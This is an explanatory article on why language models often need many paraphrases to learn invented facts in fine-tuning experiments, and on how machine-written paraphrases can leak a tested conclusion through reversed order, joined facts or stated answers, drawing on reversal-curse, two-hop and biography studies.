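# Paraphrase augmentation in fact-learning experiments: why models need it and how it can leak the answer

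## What fact-learning experiments test and what counts as a leak

Paraphrase augmentation means adding many rewordings of a statement to a language model's training text. Researchers use it in fact-learning experiments, where they teach a model invented facts and then ask it about something that follows from them but never appeared in the training text. Models often fail to learn a fact from a single sentence, even when it is repeated many times, and do much better when they see the fact in many wordings. Another language model usually writes these paraphrases. Some may contain the answer the tested model was supposed to infer, in which case a correct reply shows only that the model remembered what it had read.

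### How the experiments run

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Hardly anyone can search that text thoroughly, so when a model correctly answers a question about a real person, it is hard to tell whether it inferred the answer or recalled it. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing facts, training an existing model further on them (fine-tuning), and then questioning it. The model can only have learned about the invented people or products from text the experimenters control.

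Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". They then asked how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. A model that combines the two statements replies in German, although the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. Each of the two statements is a source fact, meaning a fact the experimenter wants the model to learn, in its original wording. The tested conclusion, here that Latent AI's assistant answers in German, is the statement that the model should infer at test time and that should not appear in the training data.

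These experiments test out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training to reach a conclusion when those facts are absent from the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer by one of the researchers behind the Pangolin experiments, Evans (2026) stresses that the reasoning steps must be absent from the context too. A model that first wrote out "Pangolin answers in German" and then switched to German would be reasoning in context. Evans acknowledges that one often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it.

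One of the two kinds of test that recur in this literature checks whether a model can recall a fact in both directions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. The models could often answer forward questions, which follow the trained order ("Who is Daphne Barrington?"), but failed on backward questions, which reverse it ("Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"). The reversal curse is this failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. It disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, so the models can reverse such a statement.

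The other test uses two-hop questions, which require combining two separately learned facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, an invented town, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. Hay is the bridge entity, the item that the two facts share. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and when the two facts had come in separate documents, they did no better than chance. Newer models are better at combining facts from pretraining. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 60% of two-hop questions about such facts, against 9.7% for the older GPT-4. Facts learned in fine-tuning remain much harder to combine. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way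 Models Read Them*, edited facts about people in three models, which then recalled the new facts 97 to 100% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that used a new fact as the first step.

### What one sentence trains

The reversal curse looks strange until one writes down what training rewards. A language model reads text from left to right in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss measures how far those probabilities fell short:

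$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that really came next, and training adjusts the model's weights so as to shrink it. (Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, average over the tokens instead of summing and skip the first one, which has nothing before it. Neither choice affects the argument.)

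Now take the sentence about Daphne Barrington, and write A for the name and B for the description. The sum splits into three parts:

$$L = -\log p(A) - \log p(\text{is} \mid A) - \log p(B \mid A \text{ is})$$

The third part contains the fact, and reducing it raises the probability of the description given the name. A backward question needs the probability of the name given the description, which does not appear in the sum. The first part involves the name, but only at the start of a text, with no description before it. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) also describe the backward query as a different conditional from the one that training reinforces.

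"A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and nothing in the loss ties the probability of one to the probability of the other. If the model were a single consistent table of probabilities over facts, Bayes' theorem would give $p(A \mid B)$ from $p(B \mid A)$ and the separate probabilities of A and B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied a model small enough to allow proofs. In its simplest form, the model is a matrix with one score for each ordered pair of tokens. Training on the pair $(x, y)$ can raise the score for $y$ after $x$ without raising the score for $x$ after $y$. They proved that the loss on the trained pairs can become arbitrarily small while the loss on a held-out reversal stays large, even though training included all the other pairs in both orders.

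The same analysis applies to chains. A one-layer model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" struggles to predict C directly from A, because training has never strengthened that link. Zhu and colleagues conclude from both cases that a model might need to have seen B after A in the same training sequence to predict B from A. This doesn't always hold, since real models are larger and sometimes combine separately learned facts. But it gives experimenters a reason to worry about any training text in which the answer comes after the cue that the test question will supply.

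### Paraphrases and three kinds of leak

An experimenter who trained only on hand-written source facts could check every sentence for such text in a few minutes. But verbatim repetition, or training on identical copies of one sentence, often leaves the model unable to use the fact, as Berglund and colleagues first found with their chatbots. So researchers add paraphrases, which are differently worded versions meant to carry the same content as the source fact. A generator, either a language model or a set of templates, writes them.

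There are soon too many paraphrases to read carefully. In the Pangolin work, ChatGPT wrote 300 rewordings of each chatbot description, some of which added information that the original did not contain. *The Reversal Curse* turned 90 facts into 3,600 training sentences, with GPT-4 filling out templates. Some recent experiments don't start from hand-written facts. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), generative AI tools produced both the false facts and the documents about them. The paraphrases make the fact usable, but each one is also new training text that no person wrote.

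A leak is training text that gives the model the tested conclusion, or a direct association that yields it, so the model doesn't need to infer it. A leak can arise in three ways.

The generator may reverse a relation. For example, it rewrites the source fact about Daphne Barrington as "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington." This is a faithful paraphrase in good English, but it trains the conditional that was missing from the sum above, so a backward question then measures recall.

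It may also join two facts that the experimenter meant to keep apart, as in "Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing." Neither fact is new, but Showing now comes after Russ in the same text, so the model can learn to link Russ directly to the town, without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues give this as a likely reason why their models answered two-hop questions when both facts appeared in the same document.

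The generator may also state the conclusion outright, as in "Russ's spouse was born in Showing." This is the crudest kind of leak, and it still turns up in work on making models use new facts. CaKE, a method for editing facts in a model, adds practice questions and reasoning text written by a language model for each edited fact. In Shi's comparison, it raised overall accuracy on multi-step questions to between 0.73 and 0.75, from between 0.67 and 0.71 with plain training on paraphrases. Shi traced the whole gain to questions whose answer was already in the training text. On 213 questions whose answer was never the newly written item, CaKE scored between 0.27 and 0.34, and plain training scored 0.30.

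### Why the test decides the criterion

The training text as a whole has to imply the tested conclusion, or the model would have nothing to infer it from, so that implication alone can't count as a leak. When checking the augmented text for leaks, the experimenter can control where the premises appear, which depends on how many premises there are.

A two-hop test depends on two facts, which can sit in different documents. A document leaks the answer if it entails the tested conclusion by itself. Here a document means one training example, the stretch of text over which the loss is computed. "Hay was born in Showing" passes on its own. The sentence that mentions both the marriage and the birthplace fails, and so does the one that says where Russ's spouse was born.

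This rule is somewhat too strict in one case and too lax in another. It rejects "Showing is the birthplace of Hay, Russ's spouse" because the sentence entails the conclusion. But Russ comes after Showing in that sentence, and Balesni and colleagues point out that the first entity can become predictive of the third only if the third appears later in the document. Discarding such a sentence loses only one paraphrase, so the strictness does little harm. The laxness matters more because the rule allows "Russ spent the summer in Showing", which entails nothing about where his spouse was born but trains the model to produce Showing, the right answer, after Russ. A careful audit of a two-hop dataset would therefore also flag any document that mentions the first and third entities together.

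The entailment rule for two-hop tests doesn't work for reversal tests, which have only one premise. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description in *The Reversal Curse* to fit exactly one person, so "A is B" is a statement of identity, and "B is A" follows by symmetry. The source fact and all its paraphrases therefore entail the tested conclusion, and the two-hop rule would exclude the entire training set. The criterion has to be word order instead. An order-preserving paraphrase keeps the two linked items in the order of the source fact and is safe. An order-changing paraphrase puts the second item before the first and is a leak.

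*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives good evidence that word order matters because it determines whether a model has to predict A with B in view. The paper studies training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in, which lets the model practise producing A from a sentence that still shows B. On three sets of invented facts, these methods reached between 16.7% and 100% accuracy on backward questions. When the researchers changed the training so that the model never had to predict A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three. A model that reads left to right has to predict A with B in view only when A comes after B. The word-order criterion therefore applies to that kind of model, and it would not rule out leaks in an experiment that trained by filling in blanks.

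It also applies to every mention in a document, not just the first. *The Reversal Curse* gives an example of ordinary prose in which one sentence introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman to travel to space, and the next begins "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". The first sentence keeps the order, but the second reverses it by putting the description before the name.

The two criteria can give opposite verdicts on the same text. Suppose the source facts are again that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing:

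| Training sentence | Reversal test: "Who was born in Showing?" | Two-hop test: "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hay was born in Showing. | No leak | No leak |
| Showing is the town where Hay was born. | Leak | No leak |
| Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. | No leak | Leak |
| Russ's spouse was born in Showing. | No leak | Leak |

In the Pangolin experiments, one of ChatGPT's paraphrases was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the language before the name, the reverse of the source fact. This did not leak the answer, because the test named the chatbot and checked for the language. If the test had asked which chatbot answers in German, the paraphrase would have given it away.

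Whether a training sentence counts as a leak depends on which fact is being tested, as well as on the kind of test. *The Reversal Curse* included a group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, in the hope that the models would learn the general pattern, and kept those celebrities out of the evaluation. Balesni and colleagues trained on complete two-hop questions and answers for 450 of their 693 invented trios and tested on the other 243. A reversed sentence or a stated conclusion is acceptable for the names used to teach the pattern, but it is a leak for the names used in the test. An audit therefore needs the list of tested conclusions as well as the training text, and a dataset that passed for one experiment needs a new audit before it is used in another.

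## Evidence that models need many phrasings of a fact

Adding paraphrases to fact-learning experiments goes back to the chatbot tests of Berglund and colleagues, and Balesni and colleagues followed their example in their main two-hop tests. The strength of the evidence for this practice matters because the more paraphrases a test needs, the more machine-written text someone has to check for leaks.

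### Identical copies against paraphrases

The experiments used seven invented chatbots, each with one task. Besides the German-speaking Pangolin, they included Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code; Raccoon, which gives the antonym of an adjective; and Quokka, which replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers first fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description. They then asked 100 questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. The model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. The model scored lower after five passes through the data than after one.

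Training for a single pass on 300 paraphrases instead of the 300 copies raised accuracy to 17%. Some versions of the experiment also included demonstrations, worked examples of three other chatbots doing their own tasks. These could teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour. With paraphrases and 50 demonstrations for each of those chatbots, accuracy reached about 37%. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, accuracy was no higher than the 2% baseline.

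Another comparison held dataset size fixed and varied the share of paraphrases among the copies. With no paraphrases, accuracy was about 0%. With 10% paraphrases, or roughly 30 of the 300 texts per chatbot, accuracy was significantly above the baseline. The amount of training text therefore can't explain the gain. Berglund and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient" for out-of-context reasoning in their setup.

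Accuracy differed widely between tasks. With paraphrases and demonstrations, GPT-3 produced Quokka's fixed sentence every time, gave antonyms 70% of the time and calling codes 60% of the time, but never answered in German. In a two-hop version with a different prompt, GPT-3 models did reply in German to most questions. Average accuracy also ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the wording of the test prompt. The experiments are therefore good evidence that paraphrases help, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

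Identical copies of a fact might have worked with better training settings. Berglund and colleagues took their settings from an earlier, simpler version of the task and did not retune them.

### Wording and order in invented biographies

GPT-3 had already been trained on a large part of the web before it was trained on facts about Pangolin. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch so that they controlled all the training data. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, in that order. The person's name appeared only at the start, and the later sentences used pronouns.

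After this pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the other half and counted only exact answers as correct. The model could learn how to answer questions from the examples about the first group, but it had to get the facts about the second group from their biographies.

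With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. It had memorised the text, since it predicted the first token of each fact in the biography itself more than 99% of the time. Its best score was 33%, on birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography. A model more than five times as large still had this problem after training on each biography 1,350 times.

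Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies in three ways. Multiplicity means writing several biographies of the same person in different words. Permutation means shuffling the sentences. Full-name augmentation replaces each pronoun with the person's full name. All three could help, and the effects of the first two were very uneven:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
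|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Five random orders of identical sentences helped more than five different wordings in one order, so "many phrasings" slightly misdescribes what the model needed, at least in this experiment. The 4.4% result came from shuffling each biography once. This makes the dataset as a whole more varied, but the model still sees only one version of each person's biography, and the birth date no longer always follows the name. The variety has to be among the texts about the same person.

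The name moves to whichever sentence comes first, so shuffling does not reverse the order of a name and a fact. But across the copies, it does put any two of the six facts in both orders. Anyone testing whether the model can give a person's birth city from their university would therefore have to treat the shuffled biographies as order-changing paraphrases.

### Recent events and newer models

Both experiments used artificial text. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) instead used Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training cutoffs of their three models. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each passage and tested the models on 910 four-option multiple-choice questions.

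Fine-tuning on the original passages barely changed accuracy for two of the models and lowered it for the third. Mistral 7B went from 48.1% to 50.4%, and Llama 2 7B fell from 35.3% to 21.9%, which is below chance. With ten paraphrases, Mistral reached 58.8% and Llama 2 reached 39.2%. Accuracy rose for all three models with every increase in the number of paraphrases. The gains are much smaller than in the biographies, partly because the models could already answer many of the questions by reasoning from what they knew. More paraphrases also meant more training text in each pass, so this experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

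Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, revised in 2026, provide a better test on newer models. They used three datasets:

- **Names and descriptions.** This set has 60 statements about fictitious people from the reversal-curse experiments. Half put the name first and half put the description first, and each statement has 30 paraphrases.
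- **Biographies.** These are 100 six-sentence biographies in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, with five paraphrases each.
- **Wikipedia.** This set has 94 articles about events in 2025, with ten paraphrases each in the version used here.

All these paraphrases preserve the order of the original. Pan and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-1, which here is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. A wrong answer can score high on this measure. For example, "California Institute of Technology" scores 0.75 if the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Scores close to 0 or 1 are easy to interpret, but a score of 0.4 does not mean that the model got 40% of the questions right.

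The table gives the scores on forward questions, first without paraphrases and then with them.

| Model | Name, then description | Description, then name | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.374 → 0.910 | 0.017 → 0.925 | 0.121 → 0.962 | 0.377 → 0.685 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.230 → 0.951 | 0.017 → 0.967 | 0.032 → 0.988 | 0.292 → 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.966 → 0.987 | 0.367 → 0.954 | 0.357 → 0.956 | 0.676 → 0.712 |
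| Qwen3 4B | 0.137 → 0.962 | 0.000 → 0.975 | 0.103 → 0.994 | 0.509 → 0.675 |

On the invented facts, order-preserving paraphrases raised most scores from near zero to above 0.9, but they hardly helped on backward questions about the same facts. Pan and colleagues trained models with and without paraphrases for many passes, and the table shows the best score each reached, so the difference does not come from stopping the comparison models too early or too late. Without paraphrases, accuracy rose only at the beginning and then fell as the model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the exact training text at the expense of answering new questions.

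The gains on Wikipedia articles were smaller, as they were for Ovadia and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 0.31 and Qwen2.5 7B gained less than 0.04. Experimenters who use realistic articles should not expect the jump from 0.121 to 0.962 seen with the biographies.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

These later tests all measure whether the model can recall a fact stated in the training text, while the chatbot tests measured whether it could act on the fact. A model can correctly state that Pangolin answers in German and still reply in English.

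Berglund and colleagues measured separately whether models could state a chatbot's task and whether they could perform it. With enough data, even the smallest models learned to state the task in response to prompts that were not in the training data. The small models improved much less at performing it.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can recall facts without training on paraphrases. They trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots, each labelled with one of two fictitious news sources. For some chatbots, the training data also included an unlabelled description, which matched the more reliable source. The researchers then asked the model only to name the other chatbots' tasks. When one source was always right, the model gave that source's version 98% of the time, although the training data contained no paraphrases.

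O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on newer models in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught two Qwen3 models invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." Some questions asked for the fact, and others required the model to use it, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepted a reply that merely stated the relevant fact. The difference between the two scores indicates how often a model could recite the fact without applying it.

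Models trained on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats had lenient accuracy 26 to 28 percentage points higher than their strict accuracy. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. This was true of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and for the smaller model it was true whether training updated all the weights or only a small added set. More repetition didn't close the gap. After 192 training steps instead of 24, the model still answered recall questions well but didn't consistently improve on questions that required it to use the fact.

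Some of the varied examples spelled out a consequence of the fact, which made them a flawed test of phrasing because they could have leaked the kind of conclusion that the questions asked for. O'Neill and colleagues therefore ran a control with 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it back. On 32 facts, the gap was 27.4 points with repetition and 5.4 with the control examples, so the worked consequences cannot account for most of the change. A smaller gap could also mean that the model stated the fact less often, but in the main comparison the varied examples also gave higher strict accuracy.

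Varied phrasing also helped the models retain what they had learned. When O'Neill and colleagues taught the 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts one after another, it ended with 1% strict accuracy on the first nineteen if each fact was taught as a repeated statement, and 46% if each was taught with varied examples. In a further experiment that crossed the two kinds of training, accuracy on an earlier fact depended on how the later ones were phrased. It was 8 or 9% when the later facts were repeated statements and 44 to 48% when they were varied, however the model had learned the earlier fact. Repetition moved the weights further in the same number of steps, which may be part of the reason. Paraphrases could therefore help partly by doing less damage to other facts, although most fact-learning experiments mix their facts together instead of teaching them in sequence.

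### When one phrasing is enough

Models don't always need many phrasings of a fact to learn it. In the table from Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.966 without paraphrases on statements that put the name first, so adding 30 paraphrases of each statement could hardly improve the score. The same model scored only 0.367 when the description came first and 0.357 on the biographies, so it still needed paraphrases for other kinds of text. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 0.137 on the name-first statements.

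Balesni and colleagues provide a stronger exception, because their test required the model to use the facts. In a separate experiment from the one about Russ and Hay, they taught Llama 3 8B facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They used one phrasing per fact, trained for several passes and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The model correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about the new facts. Without writing out any steps, it also correctly answered about 20% of two-hop questions, such as "In what year was Nadia's favourite programming language released?"

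Twenty per cent is well above chance, and the score was limited because the model knew the required real-world fact only about 65% of the time. A model that had only memorised the sentence about Nadia could not have answered these questions. In preliminary tests, neither paraphrases, the learning rate nor the number of passes explained why this experiment succeeded when the one with two invented facts had failed. A single phrasing can therefore be enough for out-of-context reasoning. The result also makes the untuned settings in the chatbot experiments look more important, but it doesn't show whether tuning would have made GPT-3 succeed on 300 identical copies.

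The timing and format of the training text can also affect how many paraphrases a model needs. Allen-Zhu and Li obtained 86.6% accuracy with one biography per person when they mixed the questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, instead of training on them afterwards. The people in the test still appeared only in their biographies. Training methods that corrupt or hide part of the text can also reduce the need for paraphrases. On a dataset about companies, *KItCAT* (2026) reports 27.6% accuracy with one such method, compared with 27.4% with tenfold rephrasing.

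Batch size, the number of texts that contribute to each update of the weights, may explain why some researchers found no benefit from paraphrases. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They put these documents in every batch and filled the remaining space with general text.

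With a batch size of 64, a model with 7 billion parameters improved for about 20 exposures to identical documents and then became sharply worse. Cycling through the original and nine paraphrases kept it improving for about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, identical documents worked nearly as well as paraphrases on questions that required an inference, and they worked better on plain factual recall in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues think the additional general text in a large batch prevents the same overfitting that paraphrases prevent. Paraphrases slightly harmed the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters.

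A dependence on batch size would reconcile two earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and found large gains from paraphrases, while Chang and colleagues (2024) used 2,048 and found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. The other positive results also come from small batches: O'Neill and colleagues used a batch size of 1, Berglund and colleagues used 8 for GPT-3, and Ovadia and colleagues used 64. Fact-learning experiments usually fine-tune on a small set of invented facts, so most of them probably use batches small enough for paraphrases to help.

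By the same reasoning, one could instead mix identical copies of the source facts with a lot of ordinary text, which would leave less text to audit. Berglund and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into their chatbot data, up to 80% of the total, and accuracy fell only modestly. However, they used paraphrased descriptions throughout that test, so it doesn't show whether ordinary text could have replaced the paraphrases.

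A large batch does not guarantee that the model learns much. When Lee and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024, accuracy on multiple-choice inference questions was 41.3% before training, 42.1% after training on identical documents and 41.7% with paraphrases. Adding versions of the material written as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers raised accuracy to 49.2%. These versions go well beyond rewording, and they give a generator more opportunities to add a conclusion that isn't in the source.

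### How many phrasings are enough

These experiments used from five to 300 paraphrases, and the useful minimum for simple facts seems to be near the lower end of that range. Five reworded and shuffled biographies per person were enough for 96.6% accuracy. Pan and colleagues reached at least 0.956 on their biographies with five order-preserving paraphrases each. In the chatbot experiments, an effect was visible with about 30 paraphrases among 300 texts, but models still struggled to act on the descriptions even when all 300 were different. For the news passages, accuracy was still rising at ten paraphrases, the most that Ovadia and colleagues tried.

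Experimenters often use many more than the five versions that Allen-Zhu and Li found sufficient. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites their finding but uses between 200 and 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, to resemble natural text more closely. GPT-5.5-mini wrote the documents, which include imitation blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, and which state or imply the fact in question. One person could check five paraphrases of each of 100 biographies for leaks in a few days, but hundreds of documents per entity in several languages would require an automatic check.

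## Why varied phrasing helps and which training methods need less of it

A small model learned facts from five reworded and shuffled biographies per person that it could not retrieve after hundreds of passes over a single biography. If researchers knew what the variation does inside the model, they might get the same effect without a generator, which would leave far less machine-written text to check for leaks. Evidence supports three overlapping explanations. Varied text may make the model store a fact under the person's name. It may help the model learn a fact it can use, whereas from plain statements it learns only which words go together. Or it may just stop the model from overfitting the exact training text.

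### Storing the fact under the name

In the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, the employer comes after four other facts. A model predicting "Meta Platforms" can use either the person's name or those facts. With only one biography per person, a birth date and a degree from MIT identify the employer as well as the name does. A question that gives only the name then lacks the cue the model learned to rely on.

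Allen-Zhu and Li tested this idea with probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They froze the trained model, fed it biographies and stopped at six positions, each just before one of the six facts. At each position, they used a linear probe to predict all six facts from the model's last layer. If the probe can predict the employer before the biography has stated any fact, the model has linked the employer to the name. If the probe can predict it only at the position right before the employer appears, the model has probably relied on the text in between.

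With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy on the employer stayed at about 2%, close to guessing, until the position immediately before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it was 99.9% before the first fact. The results for rewording alone and shuffling alone help explain why the two methods had uneven effects. When the model was trained on five wordings in a fixed order, the probe at the first position predicted the birth city 44.6% of the time, but the employer only 5.5% of the time. When the model was trained on the same six sentences in five random orders, the probe predicted the employer 97% of the time. Unlike rewording alone, shuffling breaks the link between a fact and the facts that used to precede it.

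A second probe gave the model only a person's full name. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but in another dataset, the order of the facts affected which ones the model linked. Allen-Zhu and Li grouped the sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs, always keeping the birth date before the birth city, the university before the field of study, and the employer before the city of work. The probe then predicted the second fact of a pair much better once the first had appeared. The model had linked the two facts directly, and such links make a two-hop test unreliable when both facts share a document.

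The most useful of these results for experimenters is that paraphrasing some people's biographies improved recall of facts about others whose own text never changed. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of another 100,000 people, each with five reworded and shuffled versions, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this second group. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probes again showed that the model encoded their facts at their names. Replacing the second group with general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Experimenters may therefore be able to paraphrase only facts that the test never uses and leave the tested facts in their original wording, which a person can check. However, the experiment measured only recall, and the model was trained from scratch on a very large set of similar biographies.

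Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025, *How do language models learn facts?*) also trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, to study how a model comes to look up facts by name. Each time a person appeared, the biography used a new selection of templates and a new sentence order. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, then stopped improving for a long time, and only then learned facts about individuals. During the plateau, they attended more and more to the name when predicting a fact. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this attention matters for learning because the error on a wrong prediction can then change how the model processes the name, instead of being spread over irrelevant words.

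To test the argument, they saved a model's attention patterns at different stages of training and imposed them on a new model as it trained. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from very early in training, when the model attended more to the type of fact than to the name, the new model learned more slowly than it did with untrained patterns. A separate comparison showed that random sentence order was crucial and that some variety in wording was also needed, in agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li.

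This explanation fits biographies better than other fact-learning experiments. Large pretrained models already look up facts by name, yet the Llama models that Pan and colleagues tested still needed paraphrases to learn new facts. They needed them even for single sentences about one person, which contain no earlier facts that a model could use instead of the name. The need for paraphrases in those cases must have another cause.

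### Facts that a model can state but not use

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue that ordinary statements mainly teach a model which words appear together. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. For instance, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on one of two kinds of text.

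The first kind, called narrative text, states each fact directly using ten templates. The second, called referencing text, never states the fact. One passage assigns colours to four cities, with Copperton in green, and then says that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The colours and the three other cities change from passage to passage. To predict "green", the model has to work out which of the four cities is Andoria's capital. Other templates turn the fact into a multiple-choice question whose answer is a letter.

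Zhang and colleagues used two ratios to tell co-occurrence from knowledge of the fact. Let $t$ be the right city, $t'$ another city, $q$ the words "The capital city of Andoria is", and $q_{\text{not}}$ the same words followed by "not":

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid q)}{p(t' \mid q)} \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid q)}{p(t \mid q_{\text{not}})}$$

A model that knows the fact should score well above 1 on both the comparison ratio and the negation ratio. After training on narrative text, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, so they were about as likely to produce Copperton after "is not" as after "is". Training on referencing text raised both ratios, which suggests that a general weakness with negation does not fully explain the low negation ratio after narrative training.

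Models trained on referencing text were also better at using the facts they had learned. Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly after either kind of training. On two-hop questions, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, it scored 38.8% after narrative text and 92.5% after referencing text. The 70B model scored 35.0% and 91.2%. None of the templates Zhang and colleagues list puts a country and an animal in the same passage, so this gain doesn't look like a leak. On real facts that had recently changed, referencing text raised the 8B model's accuracy on multi-hop questions from 61.3% to 74.6%.

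Their results on reverse questions, such as which country has Copperton as its capital, are much weaker evidence. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 97.5%, but most of the narrative templates for capitals already put the city before the country. The passage about colours does too, and although it also names three other cities, those vary while Copperton always appears. Both kinds of text therefore train the model to predict the country after seeing the right city, so the scores can't show that it inferred the reversal.

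The experiment also does not compare one phrasing with many, since the narrative text already used ten. Models trained on those ten phrasings were still poor at using the fact, while training on text that required them to use it worked well. This may be why the control examples of O'Neill and colleagues, which asked for the fact as well as restating it, closed most of the gap between reciting a fact and applying it.

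Zhang and colleagues also tried to locate the two kinds of learning in the model. They undid the fine-tuning changes one layer after another and retested the model each time. After narrative training, answers to direct questions depended on the middle layers. Performance on tasks that required more than a direct answer depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text the model had learned from.

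This led them to a training method that they call active forgetting, which uses the narrative text as it is:

1. Fine-tune the model on the text in the ordinary way.
2. Reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their values before fine-tuning, and keep the changes in the lowest third.
3. Fine-tune again on the same text.

The reasoning is that the model learns co-occurrence quickly, which soon brings the loss as low as it can go, and then nothing pushes the model to learn more until the reset raises the loss again. For the 8B model, accuracy on two-hop questions about the invented countries rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, and accuracy on the real facts rose from 61.3% to 66.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start gave 40.5% and 59.6%, so the benefit comes from the reset. Active forgetting can't create a leak, because it adds no text and changes no word order, but it gives only a small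 part of the gain from the referencing text.

### Changing only the format

A model may also do badly on questions because it has fitted the exact string it was trained on. The simplest test is to change the string but not its words. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made extra copies of each document by wrapping it in quotation marks, asterisks or brackets, putting spaces, tabs or pound signs before it, and inserting extra spaces between words. They then trained the model with next-token prediction as usual.

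They trained Qwen 2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people and counted exact answers:

| Training text | Ordinary training | With reformatted copies | With reformatted copies and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per person | 7.1% | 24.3% | 43.2% |
| Three wordings per person | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.9% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model towards weights where the loss stays low even after a small worst-case change. All versions used the same number of training steps.

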